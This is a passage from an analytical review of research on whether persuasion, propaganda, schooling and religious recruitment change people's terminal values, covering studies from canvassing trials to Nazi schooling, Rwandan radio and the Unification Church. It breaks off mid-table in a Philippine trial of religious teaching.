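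The canvassers aimed to make compassion more prominent in voters' minds, an idea for which Kalla and Broockman cite Rokeach. Of the policy questions, one about compassion showed the largest effect. But the surveys did not measure how much voters generally valued compassion, or whether they became kinder towards groups the canvassers had not mentioned, such as prisoners. A voter who already valued compassion may simply have applied it to people she had left out. Some of the change also came from people who already leaned towards the canvassers' side. The share of policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 per cent, while the share they supported at all rose by only about two points.

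The technique also reduced prejudice against transgender people, though the effect was smaller in later trials than in the first. Broockman and Kalla's first trial, with 501 voters in South Florida, found an effect of 0.16. Later trials found effects of 0.08 for face-to-face conversations and 0.04 for phone calls. Showing voters a video of other people's stories worked as well as exchanging stories in person, so the technique did not depend on voters finding a parallel in their own lives.

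The effects of persuasion do not always last. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025), in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes*, found that deep canvassing increased support for sending fewer people to jail after a week, but that the effect held up poorly against an opposing message and after six months. *Deep canvassing using AI* found that the effect of conversations led by an AI system fell by more than half within five weeks. In a trial described by Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026) in *Pounding the Pavement*, canvassers who argued against campaign finance reform may even have increased support for it.

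### Moral conviction

The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term "moral conviction" for an attitude that a person experiences as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. Two people may oppose the death penalty equally strongly, one because she thinks it wastes money and the other because she thinks killing is wrong. Only the second holds her view as a moral conviction. People think others should share their moral convictions, but not their tastes. Researchers usually measure moral conviction by asking people how much their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs.

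In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Bauman and Sargis found that people with stronger moral convictions wanted to keep a greater distance from those who disagreed with them, even after adjustment for how extreme, important and certain the attitudes were. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka placed students who opposed torture in an online discussion where everyone else appeared to support it. Those who saw their opposition as a moral matter conformed less, both in what they told the group and in what they reported privately.

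These experiments tested social pressure more than argument. The researchers also could not assign convictions at random, so people with moral convictions may differ in other ways that make them harder to sway. The right kind of argument can also persuade them. *Challenging Moral Attitudes with Moral Messages* (Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty, 2019) presented people with arguments against their own views. Moral arguments worked better than practical ones on people whose attitudes had a moral basis, and practical arguments worked better on everyone else.

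A persuader may also be able to weaken people's moral conviction about an issue. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) found that moral arguments led people to see an issue in more moral terms, while practical arguments led them to see it in less moral terms. But a person who stops seeing an issue as moral has not necessarily given up a value. For example, she may care about privacy as much as before but no longer think that a particular technology threatens it.

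### Arguing from the listener's own values

Moral reframing uses this gap between issues and values by arguing for a position from values the opponent already holds. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer found that American conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples are patriotic citizens than after reading an argument from equality. Liberals supported military spending more when the argument was that the armed forces help poor people and minorities to advance.

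In the model from the first section, reframing changes a person's beliefs about how a policy would affect her values, but not the weights she gives those values. A conservative who gives loyalty a weight of 0.5 might at first think that same-sex marriage has no effect on it. If she comes to believe that the policy would help loyalty by 0.4, her score for the policy rises by 0.20, even if she cares no more about equality than before.

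The success of reframing therefore suggests that persuaders can achieve a lot without changing values, not that values are easy to change. Reframing might still affect values indirectly, since a campaign that constantly appeals to loyalty could make loyalty more important to its audience. An experiment that measures only support for the policy right after the message cannot detect this.

### Offers of money and sacred values

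A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material gain. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues studied how Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students responded to hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required their side to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions:

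- **The bare compromise.** Their side would give up part of its claim in exchange for peace.
- **The compromise with a material benefit.** Their side would also gain something such as money.
- **The compromise with a symbolic concession.** The other side would also give up or acknowledge something that touched on its own sacred values.

Among people who held the issue sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violent opposition. If they had been weighing gains against losses, the money should have made the deal more acceptable or, at worst, changed nothing. The symbolic concession reduced their opposition, although it brought them no material gain.

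Offering people money to give up something they value is one of the few ways to identify in advance a value that is not simply a means to something money can buy. If a person refuses more firmly when the offer goes up, that is evidence that she does not hold the value for material gain. The value may still not be terminal, because she may want a piece of land only because she thinks God commands it, or refuse the money because accepting would shame her family.

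The symbolic concession may have changed what the compromise meant, so that agreeing no longer felt like surrender, but it did not make people value the land or the right of return any less. The deals were also hypothetical, and people may refuse more firmly in a survey than in a real negotiation.

Sacred values can be fairly new. *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) found that a minority of Iranians treated the programme as sacred and became angrier when a deal to end it included economic rewards. Nobody could have held this value before the technology existed. But the programme may have become a symbol of something much older, such as national independence, in which case the underlying value was not new.

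### Defending a position one did not choose

The evidence so far suggests that deep commitments are hard to attack directly, but people can be vague about what their commitments are. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people in Sweden to mark their agreement with 12 policy proposals on a 100-millimetre line. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person, after the tablet had secretly moved two of them to the opposite side of the line.

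Participants could correct any answer, but they accepted 52 per cent of the false ones as their own. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice. Half of the participants also had to explain their answers, so those who had accepted a false one gave reasons for a view they had not expressed.

Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. Ratings moved further towards the false answer when people had accepted it than when they had corrected it, by 22 millimetres at first and about 13 millimetres after a week. By then, 41 per cent of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side from where they began, compared with 10 per cent of the corrected ones. The first shift was larger among people who had explained the false answer (about 26 millimetres) than among those who had only read it out (17 millimetres). Strandberg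 and colleagues repeated the experiment with 232 people and found the same pattern.

Comparing accepted with corrected answers exaggerates the lasting effect, because people accepted false answers mostly where they had been less confident to begin with, and such opinions tend to drift anyway. Since the answers the tablet changed were picked at random, it is fairer to compare all of them with all the unchanged ones. That difference was 12.8 millimetres at first and 4.6 after a week. If only the accepted answers were affected, their average shift was about 25 millimetres at first and 9 after a week.

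Strandberg and colleagues cite a similar experiment on which faces people found attractive. False feedback changed these preferences at first, but the effect did not last a week. In this small comparison, a taste reverted more fully than political attitudes did, perhaps because people give reasons for their politics that they can later remember.

The proposals in the Swedish experiment concerned practical matters such as who should run schools, so a changed answer need not reflect a changed value. In an earlier study, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed people's answers on moral questions, including general principles, and many people defended the reversed position. But the researchers told participants about the trick soon afterwards, so nobody knows whether any change in their principles would have lasted.

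Competitive debaters provide a more natural test, because organisers assign them a side at random shortly before each debate. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), a working paper on two international competitions, reports that debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their side, became more willing to give to charities that supported it, and grew more confident in their position. The researchers rewarded truthful answers, which gave debaters a reason to state their real views.

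The change happened before the debates began, so it came from preparing a case, not from hearing the other side. The debates themselves did not bring the two sides' views closer together. Beliefs, attitudes and willingness to give all moved in the same direction, but we can't tell from the paper's results whether the shift outlasted the competition. A debater who gives more to an animal charity after arguing for vegetarianism may care more about animals, or may only have convinced herself that they suffer more than she had thought.

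The debaters, the Swedish participants and the students who wrote essays on benevolence for Arieli, Grant and Sagiv all came up with reasons for a position that someone else had chosen. People have less reason to distrust arguments they came up with themselves than a speaker's arguments, which they may discount as attempts to influence them.

### How values change beliefs

Values can also influence beliefs. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) asked Americans how likely six factual statements were to be true, for example that every country gains economically when workers can move freely. Before answering, a random half of the 760 people in this comparison said how far they agreed with six related value statements, such as that people should be free to migrate. They received no new information.

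The gap between the average factual beliefs of the left and the right was 0.27 points on a five-point scale among people who had not seen the value statements, and 0.47 among those who had. Thinking about values had shifted each side's factual beliefs in favour of its own cause. The two shifts cancelled out, so the overall distribution of beliefs hardly changed.

The change did not clearly spread to behaviour. When Barron and colleagues gave participants $3 to divide between themselves and charities working on the same issues, the value questions had no substantial effect on how much they gave. Other participants knew in advance that they would face this choice, and could have justified keeping the money by deciding that the cause was unimportant. Knowing about the choice did not change their beliefs or values on average, though with only $3 at stake they had little need of an excuse.

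In another group, participants learned that someone else would see their answers before deciding what to donate. Unlike the debaters, they did not shift their views to be more persuasive. Barron and colleagues suggest this was because they could state a position but not argue for it.

Values may not be the whole cause of the wider gap. Being asked whether abortion should be legal also reminds people which party they support, and Barron and colleagues think the gap is partly due to people conforming with their own political side. Some participants may also have wanted their second answers to look consistent with their first. The researchers measured beliefs only once, within minutes, so the gap might have closed again by the next day.

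Even so, the result makes it harder to separate a change in values from a change in beliefs. Suppose a message makes someone care more about equality, and she then comes to believe that rent caps help the poor. A researcher who measures both only after the message might conclude that the new belief changed her attitude to rent caps, although the value had changed first. Retracting a factual claim is also a less decisive test, because a person whose values have changed may have a motive to keep believing it.

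## Propaganda, schooling and mass media

A government that controls schools and broadcasting can repeat a message for years and punish people who contradict it, whereas a political campaign reaches most people only a few times and its opponents can answer. If messages alone can change terminal values, such governments have had the best chance of doing it. Researchers can't assign people to live under a dictatorship, so most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which similar people happened to hear or be taught different things.

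### How natural experiments work

Hills block radio signals from reaching some villages. Stations may build transmitters near their supporters, so researchers compare villages at a similar altitude and distance from the transmitter. Among these villages, whether a hill blocks the signal should be unrelated to what the villagers already think.

A new curriculum can separate students if provinces adopt it in different years. Suppose province A changes its textbook a year before province B. The effect of the new book is

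effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

where A₁ is the average answer among the last students in A to use the old book, A₂ is the average among the first to use the new one, and B₁ and B₂ are the averages for students of the same ages in B, who all used the old book. If trust in officials rises from 50 to 60 per cent in A and from 50 to 54 per cent in B, the estimated effect is six percentage points. The estimate would be wrong if something else happened in A that affected only the younger students.

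Researchers can also compare people who once lived under the same government but were later divided by a border. This comparison is cruder because the two sides differ in jobs, laws and incomes as well as in what people hear.

### Schooling in Nazi Germany

Between 1933 and 1945, German schools taught racial ideology across the curriculum, and children had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to race. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to see whether people who grew up in those years were still more antisemitic than other Germans. It classed people as committed antisemites if they scored at least 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 on three of the surveys' seven questions about Jews: whether Jews have too much influence, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit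 their status as victims.

| | Average for people not born in the 1930s | Extra among people born in the 1930s, compared with all others | Extra compared only with others born before 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed antisemites | 3.6% | 5.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Average score on all seven questions | 3.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The difference in average scores is a Cohen's d of about 0.3, or 0.17 in the narrower comparison. The first figure is probably too high, because antisemitism declined from one generation to the next and most of the comparison group was younger. The second may be too low, because it compares people born in the 1930s partly with people born in the 1920s, who also attended Nazi schools. Either effect would be ordinary in a laboratory experiment that measured it the same day, but these surveys took place more than 50 years after the regime fell.

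The three questions used to identify committed antisemites are mainly about beliefs. Other questions, such as how respondents would feel about a Jewish neighbour, measure attitudes. The question closest to a value is whether Jews should have equal rights, but a person can value equality and still deny it to Jews. The surveys show a lasting change in how people saw one group, but it is unclear whether their terminal values changed too.

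It is also uncertain whether schools caused the change. Voigtländer and Voth found that the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic this generation became. They conclude that schools and youth organisations mattered most, but they argue by elimination, since schooling changed everywhere at once and left no unaffected towns for comparison. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Curriculum and Ideology* that young people may also have differed from adults in how they responded to their parents, the media and everything else around them.

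### A new politics textbook in China

Chinese provinces introduced a new high-school politics curriculum at different times between 2004 and 2010, which let Cantoni and colleagues isolate its effect. The government said openly that it wanted to shape students' outlook, and it tested the new material in the university entrance exam. The word "election" appeared twice in the old curriculum and 120 times in the new one (Cantoni, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023, *Curriculum and Ideology*, a presentation on the same research).

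In 2013, the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, from 29 provinces, and compared their answers by the method described above. The government's aims met with mixed success:

| What the government wanted students to accept | Difference among students who took the new course |
|---|---|
| Officials follow the law and deserve trust | More trust in officials |
| China has its own form of democracy | More likely to call China's political system democratic |
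| The state should guide the market | More sceptical of unrestrained markets |
| Han Chinese and ethnic minorities share one national identity | No change in Han students' attitudes to minorities, though minority students felt somewhat more Chinese |
| The environment is worth protecting | No increase in support for environmental policies |

Where the course worked, the persuasion rate was about 20 per cent, over three times the rate for American ballot-measure campaigns. If 40 per cent of students would have trusted officials anyway, the course would have raised the share to 52 per cent. The effect lasted at least until the students were at university.

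Of the five aims, concern for the environment is the closest to a terminal value, since official documents described it as a value to instil, but the attempt to instil it failed. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also promoted. If so, some students may have come to care more about nature without supporting policies that protect it, but the survey provides no evidence that they did.

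The successes are easier to explain by changed beliefs than by changed values. A student who trusts officials more may have come to think they behave better. The result on democracy may partly reflect a change in vocabulary, since the textbook uses "socialist democracy" to mean citizens taking part in politics under one-party rule. A student who learns this definition can start calling China democratic without changing her mind about how it is governed or how it should be.

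Students may also have given the answers they thought were safe. The researchers worded their questions to look unlike an exam, and the answers varied widely, so most students cannot have been reciting a single official line. However, students who took the new course knew the current official position better, so caution could have produced part of the difference between the two groups' answers. Only 19 per cent of students replied, though the rate was the same for both curricula. The published version of the study, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), describes the evidence on students' behaviour as mixed.

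### Hate radio and a radio drama in Rwanda

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which at least 500,000 Tutsis died, the radio station RTLM called on the Hutu majority to exterminate them. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) studied the effect of the broadcasts on behaviour by comparing 1,065 villages where reception differed because of hills between them and RTLM's transmitters. It measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted.

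Where RTLM reception was one standard deviation better, 12 to 13 per cent more people took part in the violence. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 prosecutions, or 10 per cent of the total, to RTLM. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
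|---|---|---|---|
| Organised, mostly by militias | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| By individuals outside such groups | 432,000 | 29,000 | 7% |

About 16,000 of the 22,000 militia cases were in villages affected by broadcasts to neighbouring villages. This suggests that much of the station's influence came through recruitment and coordination, because militia members who heard it could enlist others in the next village.

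None of this establishes that listeners came to hate Tutsis more. RTLM also told them that the government would not punish killing or looting, and that it would treat anyone who refused to take part as an enemy. This threat was credible, since militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A man could join an attack because he feared for his life or wanted his neighbour's cattle, without any change in his values. Researchers cannot distinguish these motives using court records. There are also no data on who listened. Only about a third of households owned a radio, so the effect of good reception may be a poor estimate of the effect of hearing the broadcasts.

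A later experiment used radio in Rwanda for the opposite purpose. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck randomly assigned 12 communities to listen to one of two soap operas for a year. One was about two fictional villages whose conflict resembled Rwanda's, with characters who fell in love across the divide and spoke out against violent leaders. The other was about health. Research assistants played four episodes a month to a group of about 40 adults in each community, then interviewed all 480 participants about their views.

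The reconciliation drama's writers most wanted to change listeners' beliefs about the causes of violence and about trauma, but the drama did not have the effect they intended. The two groups were equally likely to agree that mass violence builds up gradually, for example. Listeners also became less confident that people can recover from trauma, the opposite of what the writers wanted. Paluck suggests that people resist messages about things they have lived through. One participant said the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain." Almost all the participants had been in Rwanda when the genocide began, and 69 per cent had lost relatives.

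Listeners did change their answers about what Paluck calls social norms. They were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and that it is not naive to trust others. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group, a year of the drama lowered that chance to about 40 per cent. Listeners also expressed slightly more empathy for prisoners, survivors, the poor and political leaders.

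Their behaviour changed as well. At a farewell party, each community received a stereo and had to decide how to share it, while researchers quietly took notes. The first proposal was usually to give it to a local official. People raised seven objections to the first proposal in the six communities that had heard the reconciliation drama, and one in the other six. The participants thought the study was over, so they had little reason to act for the researchers' benefit.

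Paluck concludes that changing people's view of what is normal may be more effective than changing their personal beliefs. But most of the items labelled as beliefs are factual claims, while several of those labelled as norms are statements about what people should do, including the advice that participants would give their own children. In the terms used here, the drama had little effect on beliefs but did change some attitudes, and perhaps how much listeners valued openness for its own sake. They may equally have learned that their neighbours would now tolerate dissent, which would make it safer to voice a view they already held. Everyone had listened in a group and could see how the others reacted. The interviews took place at the end of the year, so they cannot show whether the change outlasted the monthly gatherings.

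### What happens when people can switch to other sources

People who live with propaganda may ignore other sources of news even when they have access to them. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. Chen and Yang then spent a few months rewarding some students for answering quizzes about stories in the foreign press, and these students kept reading foreign news after the rewards ended. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and changed some of their plans for the future.

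Broockman and Kalla tried something similar in the United States for *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). They paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative television channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN for up to seven hours a week during September 2020. Compared with viewers who got no offer, those offered payment learned facts that CNN had covered and Fox had not, became more supportive of voting by post, and judged Donald Trump somewhat less favourably. Two months later, most had gone back to their old viewing habits and the effects had largely faded.

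The results of the two experiments are consistent if attitudes depend on a person's current sources of information. The Fox viewers lost their new views after they stopped watching CNN, while the Beijing students, who continued reading, kept theirs. In both cases, the researchers mainly recorded changes in knowledge, beliefs and attitudes. If the messages had given people new terminal values, those values should have depended less on whether people continued to follow the news.

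### Forty-five years of life in East Germany

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist system and West Germans mostly under a market economy. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked who should provide for people who are unemployed, sick or old. East Germans were more likely to say that the state should, even after adjustment for income and other economic circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was shrinking, and they calculated that it would take another 20 to 40 years to disappear. Part of any such convergence comes from older people dying rather than from anyone changing their mind.

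Support for state provision is an attitude, though it could reflect how much a person values security or equality. It could also come from experience, since someone who had relied on the state for a job and a pension had reason to believe it could supply them. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln could not separate the effect of communist teaching from that of getting used to a state that provided most things.

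The two populations may not have been alike to begin with, either. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, showed that the two regions already differed in many ways before the war. They add that about a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If people who disliked state control were more likely to leave, those who stayed would have favoured it more even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

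### Whether propaganda convinces people who do not already agree

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that propaganda mostly fails to convince anyone. He thinks people check a message against what they already believe and consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning. They reject most of what a distrusted government tells them, unless it offers good arguments. Propaganda seems to work when it matches opinions its audience already holds, or gives them an excuse for what they want to do anyway. People who obey a regime without believing it usually do so because of force or reward.

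Evidence from German radio fits this argument well. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse reception. After the Nazis had established their rule, antisemitic broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews and other hostile acts in places with a history of antisemitism, but had the opposite effect where antisemitism had been rare. These effects could have cancelled out, which may also explain why Voigtländer and Voth found no overall link between radio and later antisemitism.

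Nazi schooling fits less neatly. Voigtländer and Voth measured earlier prejudice by the vote for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Their estimates imply that

extra share of committed antisemites = 4.3 + 0.4 × v

where v is the percentage of a district's vote that went to those parties, and the extra share is the gap in percentage points between people born in the 1930s and everyone else. The gap is 8.3 points in a district where the parties won 10 per cent, which supports Mercier. But it is still 4.3 points where they won nothing. Some of these districts had no antisemitic candidate to vote for, so a vote of zero does not prove that prejudice was absent. Even so, much of the estimated effect does not depend on earlier support for these parties.

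The Chinese students are harder for Mercier to explain. They knew that the Communist Party wrote their textbooks for political reasons, and they could find other views online, yet about one in five of those open to persuasion adopted positions the government wanted them to hold. Fox viewers also learned from a channel they would not normally choose. Mercier could reply that neither group had much reason to resist. Few teenagers have firm opinions about economic institutions, and a viewer who accepts a report about postal voting risks very little. This reply is plausible, but Mercier would be conceding that propaganda can create opinions where people have none, which matters a great deal when the audience is young.

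The evidence on terminal values is closer to Mercier's position. Adults mostly resisted messages that contradicted their experience or prejudices, and persuasion most clearly succeeded in creating new beliefs about facts, groups and institutions.

### Youth, years of exposure and changed lives

Some regimes nonetheless had larger or longer-lasting effects than any advertisement or campaign. This may be because their audiences were more impressionable, because the regimes had more time, or because they changed people's lives as well as what people heard.

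| Case | Age of the audience | Length of exposure | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi schooling | Children and teenagers | Up to 12 years | Compulsory youth groups, war, defeat |
| Chinese textbook | Teenagers | Up to three school years | Exams on the new material |
| Communism in East Germany | All ages | Up to 45 years | Work, property, welfare |
| RTLM | All ages | One year | War, threats, chances to loot |
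| Rwandan radio drama | Adults | One year | Monthly gatherings |
| Watching CNN | Adults | One month | Payment for watching |

Evidence from Germany gives good support to the idea that propaganda affects people more when they are young. People born before 1920 lived under the Nazis for all 12 years, longer than anyone born in the late 1930s, but they were less antisemitic in later surveys. If only the length of exposure mattered, they should have been at least as antisemitic. The comparison is imperfect because few of them were still alive in 1996, and the survivors may have been unusual. The war also killed some of the most fanatical young men. Voigtländer and Voth think this is why men born in the 1920s were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites, although women of the same age were. The idea also fits long-term surveys, in which values are least stable among the young.

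Evidence from East Germany suggests that years of exposure mattered instead, because older people differed most from their western counterparts. An East German born in 1930 was a teenager when the system began and 60 when it ended, so that generation had both early and long exposure. Someone born in 1975 also grew up under communism but lived under it for only 15 years, and the difference between East and West was smaller in that age group. Early exposure alone therefore seems to have affected attitudes to the state less than early exposure followed by decades under the same system. But young East Germans also had more time after 1990 to build a life under the new system, which could have produced the same pattern.

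In nearly all the strongest cases, institutions changed along with the messages. East Germany gave people jobs and pensions, and the Hitler Youth gave children friends, uniforms and rank. Bardi and Goodwin's theory predicts that people will come to value what their surroundings reward, whatever anyone tells them. Captors who tried to indoctrinate prisoners of war controlled the prisoners' food and company as well as what they heard. These cases show how far a regime can change people, but they overstate what its messages could have done alone.

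The Chinese reform comes closest to isolating the effect of the message. It reached teenagers for no more than three years and left most of their lives unchanged. It changed their beliefs and attitudes considerably, but not their concern for the environment or for minorities. This suggests that being young is enough to make people persuadable about how their country works, but that changing their values may take more than a textbook. The students are now in their thirties. Researchers could give them Schwartz's questionnaire and compare provinces again to see whether the attitudes they learned at school have faded or have gradually changed what they care about.

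## Cults, religious conversion and leaving violent movements

When the Korean War ended in 1953, 21 American prisoners chose to stay with their communist captors. Many Americans already feared "brainwashing", a word the journalist Edward Hunter had taken from a Chinese phrase a few years earlier. They suspected that the Chinese had found a way to replace a man's deepest values.

About 4,400 Americans went home, so the 21 who stayed were about half of one per cent of the surviving prisoners. Some may have stayed for reasons other than conversion, such as fear of punishment for informing on fellow prisoners, and most later left China. Collaboration was far more common than conversion. Julius Segal, who studied the army's prisoners, judged that 15 per cent had cooperated unduly with their captors and that only about 5 per cent had actively resisted.

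### Prisoners of the Chinese communists

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners to find out how their captors had won this cooperation. Schein's *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) describes "brainwashing" as intensive indoctrination combined with sophisticated ways of breaking up the prisoners' social groups. The captors removed leaders, rewarded informers so that men stopped trusting each other, and often withheld letters from home. According to Global Dashboard, a blog on international affairs, they also drew a prisoner in gradually. They first got him to admit something minor, such as that America had faults, then had him write and sign a list of the faults, and finally had him share it with a discussion group or on the radio.

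Under Bardi and Goodwin's theory, a man who has signed such a list may start to believe it to stay consistent, and he has no trusted friend to help him disagree. But Schein found that most collaboration was not ideological. Men did things that seemed trivial to them, and the Chinese exploited these acts.

Prisoners also confessed to crimes they had not committed, including germ warfare. The psychologist Albert Biderman described how interrogators isolated them, kept them freezing cold or prevented them from sleeping (Bryn Mawr College, *Albert Biderman*). The prisoners said whatever would make the treatment stop. Their behaviour changed a great deal without a similar change in their beliefs.

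Civilians in Chinese prisons faced a more ambitious programme, called thought reform, which aimed to change their whole outlook. For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through it. In the prisons, cellmates accused a newcomer for days on end, often while he was in chains and short of sleep, until he felt guilty without knowing what he had done. Officials then suddenly treated him kindly and made clear that the kindness depended on his confessing. Over months or years of group study, he had to reinterpret his life in communist terms. A priest, for example, might come to describe his missionary work as a service to imperialism.

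The CIA's *Review Coercive Persuasion*, a review of two books on thought reform, notes that prisoners could hardly avoid producing some sort of confession and, if necessary, evidence of conversion. What they said in prison is therefore weak evidence of what they had come to value. Lifton classed the Westerners after their release as obviously confused, apparently converted or apparently resistant. Few seemed converted. When he followed them up some years later, most had returned to something close to their earlier outlook. One exception, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, still held many of the views he had learned in prison.

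Thought reform thus produced few lasting converts among Westerners, even though their captors had a degree of control that no advertiser or campaigner has. But the Westerners went back to countries where almost everyone rejected communism. Some may have changed in prison and then changed back, as Bardi and Goodwin would expect when the surroundings no longer support a new value. The 15 Chinese are even weaker evidence of how often thought reform worked, because they had all left for Hong Kong. People it had won over were more likely to stay in China, where Lifton could not interview them.

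### Recruitment to the Unification Church

In the 1970s, many parents and journalists blamed brainwashing when young people joined new religious movements. They worried most about the Unification Church, whose members, often called Moonies, believed the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon was the Messiah. The church did not imprison its recruits, so it is a better test of what messages and social contact can do by themselves.

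The British sociologist Eileen Barker carried out the best-known study. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she recalls that it began when a member complained to her about an academic who had relied on the media and a disaffected former member. She replied that the academic had little alternative, since the church did not let researchers in. It took her about two years to start a study on her own terms, with independent funding and a complete list of British members, which let her pick interviewees at random instead of meeting only those the church wanted her to meet. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and control groups, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

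Barker's most important figures cover about 1,000 people who attended a short residential workshop in 1979. About 90 per cent had no further involvement. A 1984 *Spectator* review of her book *The Making of a Moonie* reports that 10 per cent joined for more than a week, while another account of her results gives 8 per cent. Both put full-time membership two years later at about 4 per cent, so at least half of those who joined had left by then.

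The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar pattern in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), a study of the church's 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days, 71 per cent of the guests dropped out, and 9 per cent eventually joined. He also gave the guests psychological tests at several points. Those who stayed beyond the first two days felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. The people who joined did not score higher on either measure than those who dropped out later, but they had weaker personal ties outside the group.

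Most guests did not join, which suggests that the workshops could not remake just anyone's values. Barker concluded that the outcome depended heavily on what guests were like before they arrived. Recruits were not unusually suggestible, and the guests who seemed most suggestible tended either not to join or to leave soon after joining. Many recruits had already been looking for a religious or idealistic purpose, which the church offered them.

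Critics reply that 4 per cent is a remarkable success rate for a single weekend. At the American preacher Billy Graham's crusades, they point out, about 1 per cent of the audience came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and they then went home to their families and jobs, whereas the Unification Church's recruits became full-time missionaries. The comparison is imperfect, because people who agree to spend a weekend with a religious group are already more interested than most of a stadium crowd. Still, a low rate of joining does not prove that the influence on those who joined was weak.

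Barker's British figures may also understate how well the church could recruit elsewhere. Its camp at Boonville in California recruited more systematically and had a reputation for greater success. At Barrytown in New York State, one student who insisted on leaving after a week found that nobody had called the promised taxi. When the student got one, a backpack went missing until the student threatened to sue. The obstruction made it harder to leave but apparently did not convert anyone, since none of the five guests who had resisted the leaders together on that occasion is known to have joined.

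Some sociologists think coercion matters more after people have joined. Benjamin Zablocki argued that a group can make leaving so hard, emotionally and socially, that members stay despite doubts. The workshop figures cannot rule this out because they count only how many guests joined and remained. They don't distinguish a member who stays because she has no money or friends outside the group from one who now loves its cause for its own sake.

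### What conversion changes

Someone who joins a movement such as the Unification Church may give up a career, move into a shared house and let the leader choose a spouse, all without a change in her terminal values. If she already wanted to serve God above all, coming to believe that the church's founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah could be enough to explain these changes. Hume's theory allows for this, since a new belief can redirect an old desire. A recruit who had cared nothing for God and came to value serving God for its own sake would be harder to explain on that theory.

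*Religious Conversion and Personality Change* (1999), a review by Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo, distinguishes several levels of personality. Conversion has little effect on basic traits, such as how outgoing or anxious someone is, but it can transform goals, attitudes and behaviour, as well as people's sense of who they are and what their lives are for.

This suggests that aims in life are easier to change than temperament, but most studies of conversion do not test whether a goal is terminal. A convert's goal of spreading the faith, for example, could be a new end or a new means of helping people. Converts also tend to describe their earlier lives in the terms of their new faith, which may exaggerate how much they have changed. Only measurements from before the conversion can correct for this, but researchers seldom know in advance who will convert.

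Friendships seem to be at least as important as doctrine. For *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark closely observed an early American branch of the Unification Church. People became full converts if they formed strong bonds with members and had few outside ties, or ties too distant to hold them back. Lofland and Stark came to see conversion as accepting the opinions of one's friends. Galanter's results point in the same direction, because the people who joined differed from those who left in their outside ties but not in their beliefs.

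However, neither study could assign friendships at random, and whatever makes people lonely may also make them want a new purpose. Persuasion is also hard to separate from social pressure, since recruits hear the message from friends and risk losing them if they reject it.

### A randomised trial of religious teaching

A trial in the Philippines avoids many of these problems. Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2021), in *Randomizing religion*, evaluated a programme that taught evangelical Protestant theology and values to thousands of extremely poor households. International Care Ministries, a Christian charity, normally combines this teaching with lessons on health and earning a living. The researchers randomly assigned communities to receive the full programme, only the religious part, only the practical part, or nothing. They could then estimate the effect of religious teaching from two comparisons:

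effect of religious teaching = full programme − practical part only

effect of religious teaching = religious part only − no programme

The first comparison removes the effects of the practical lessons and of meeting the charity's staff every week. The table gives the combined results.

| Outcome | Six months after the programme | 30 months after the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of religious belief and practice | Higher | No significant difference |
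| Denomination | – | Fewer Catholics, more Protestants |
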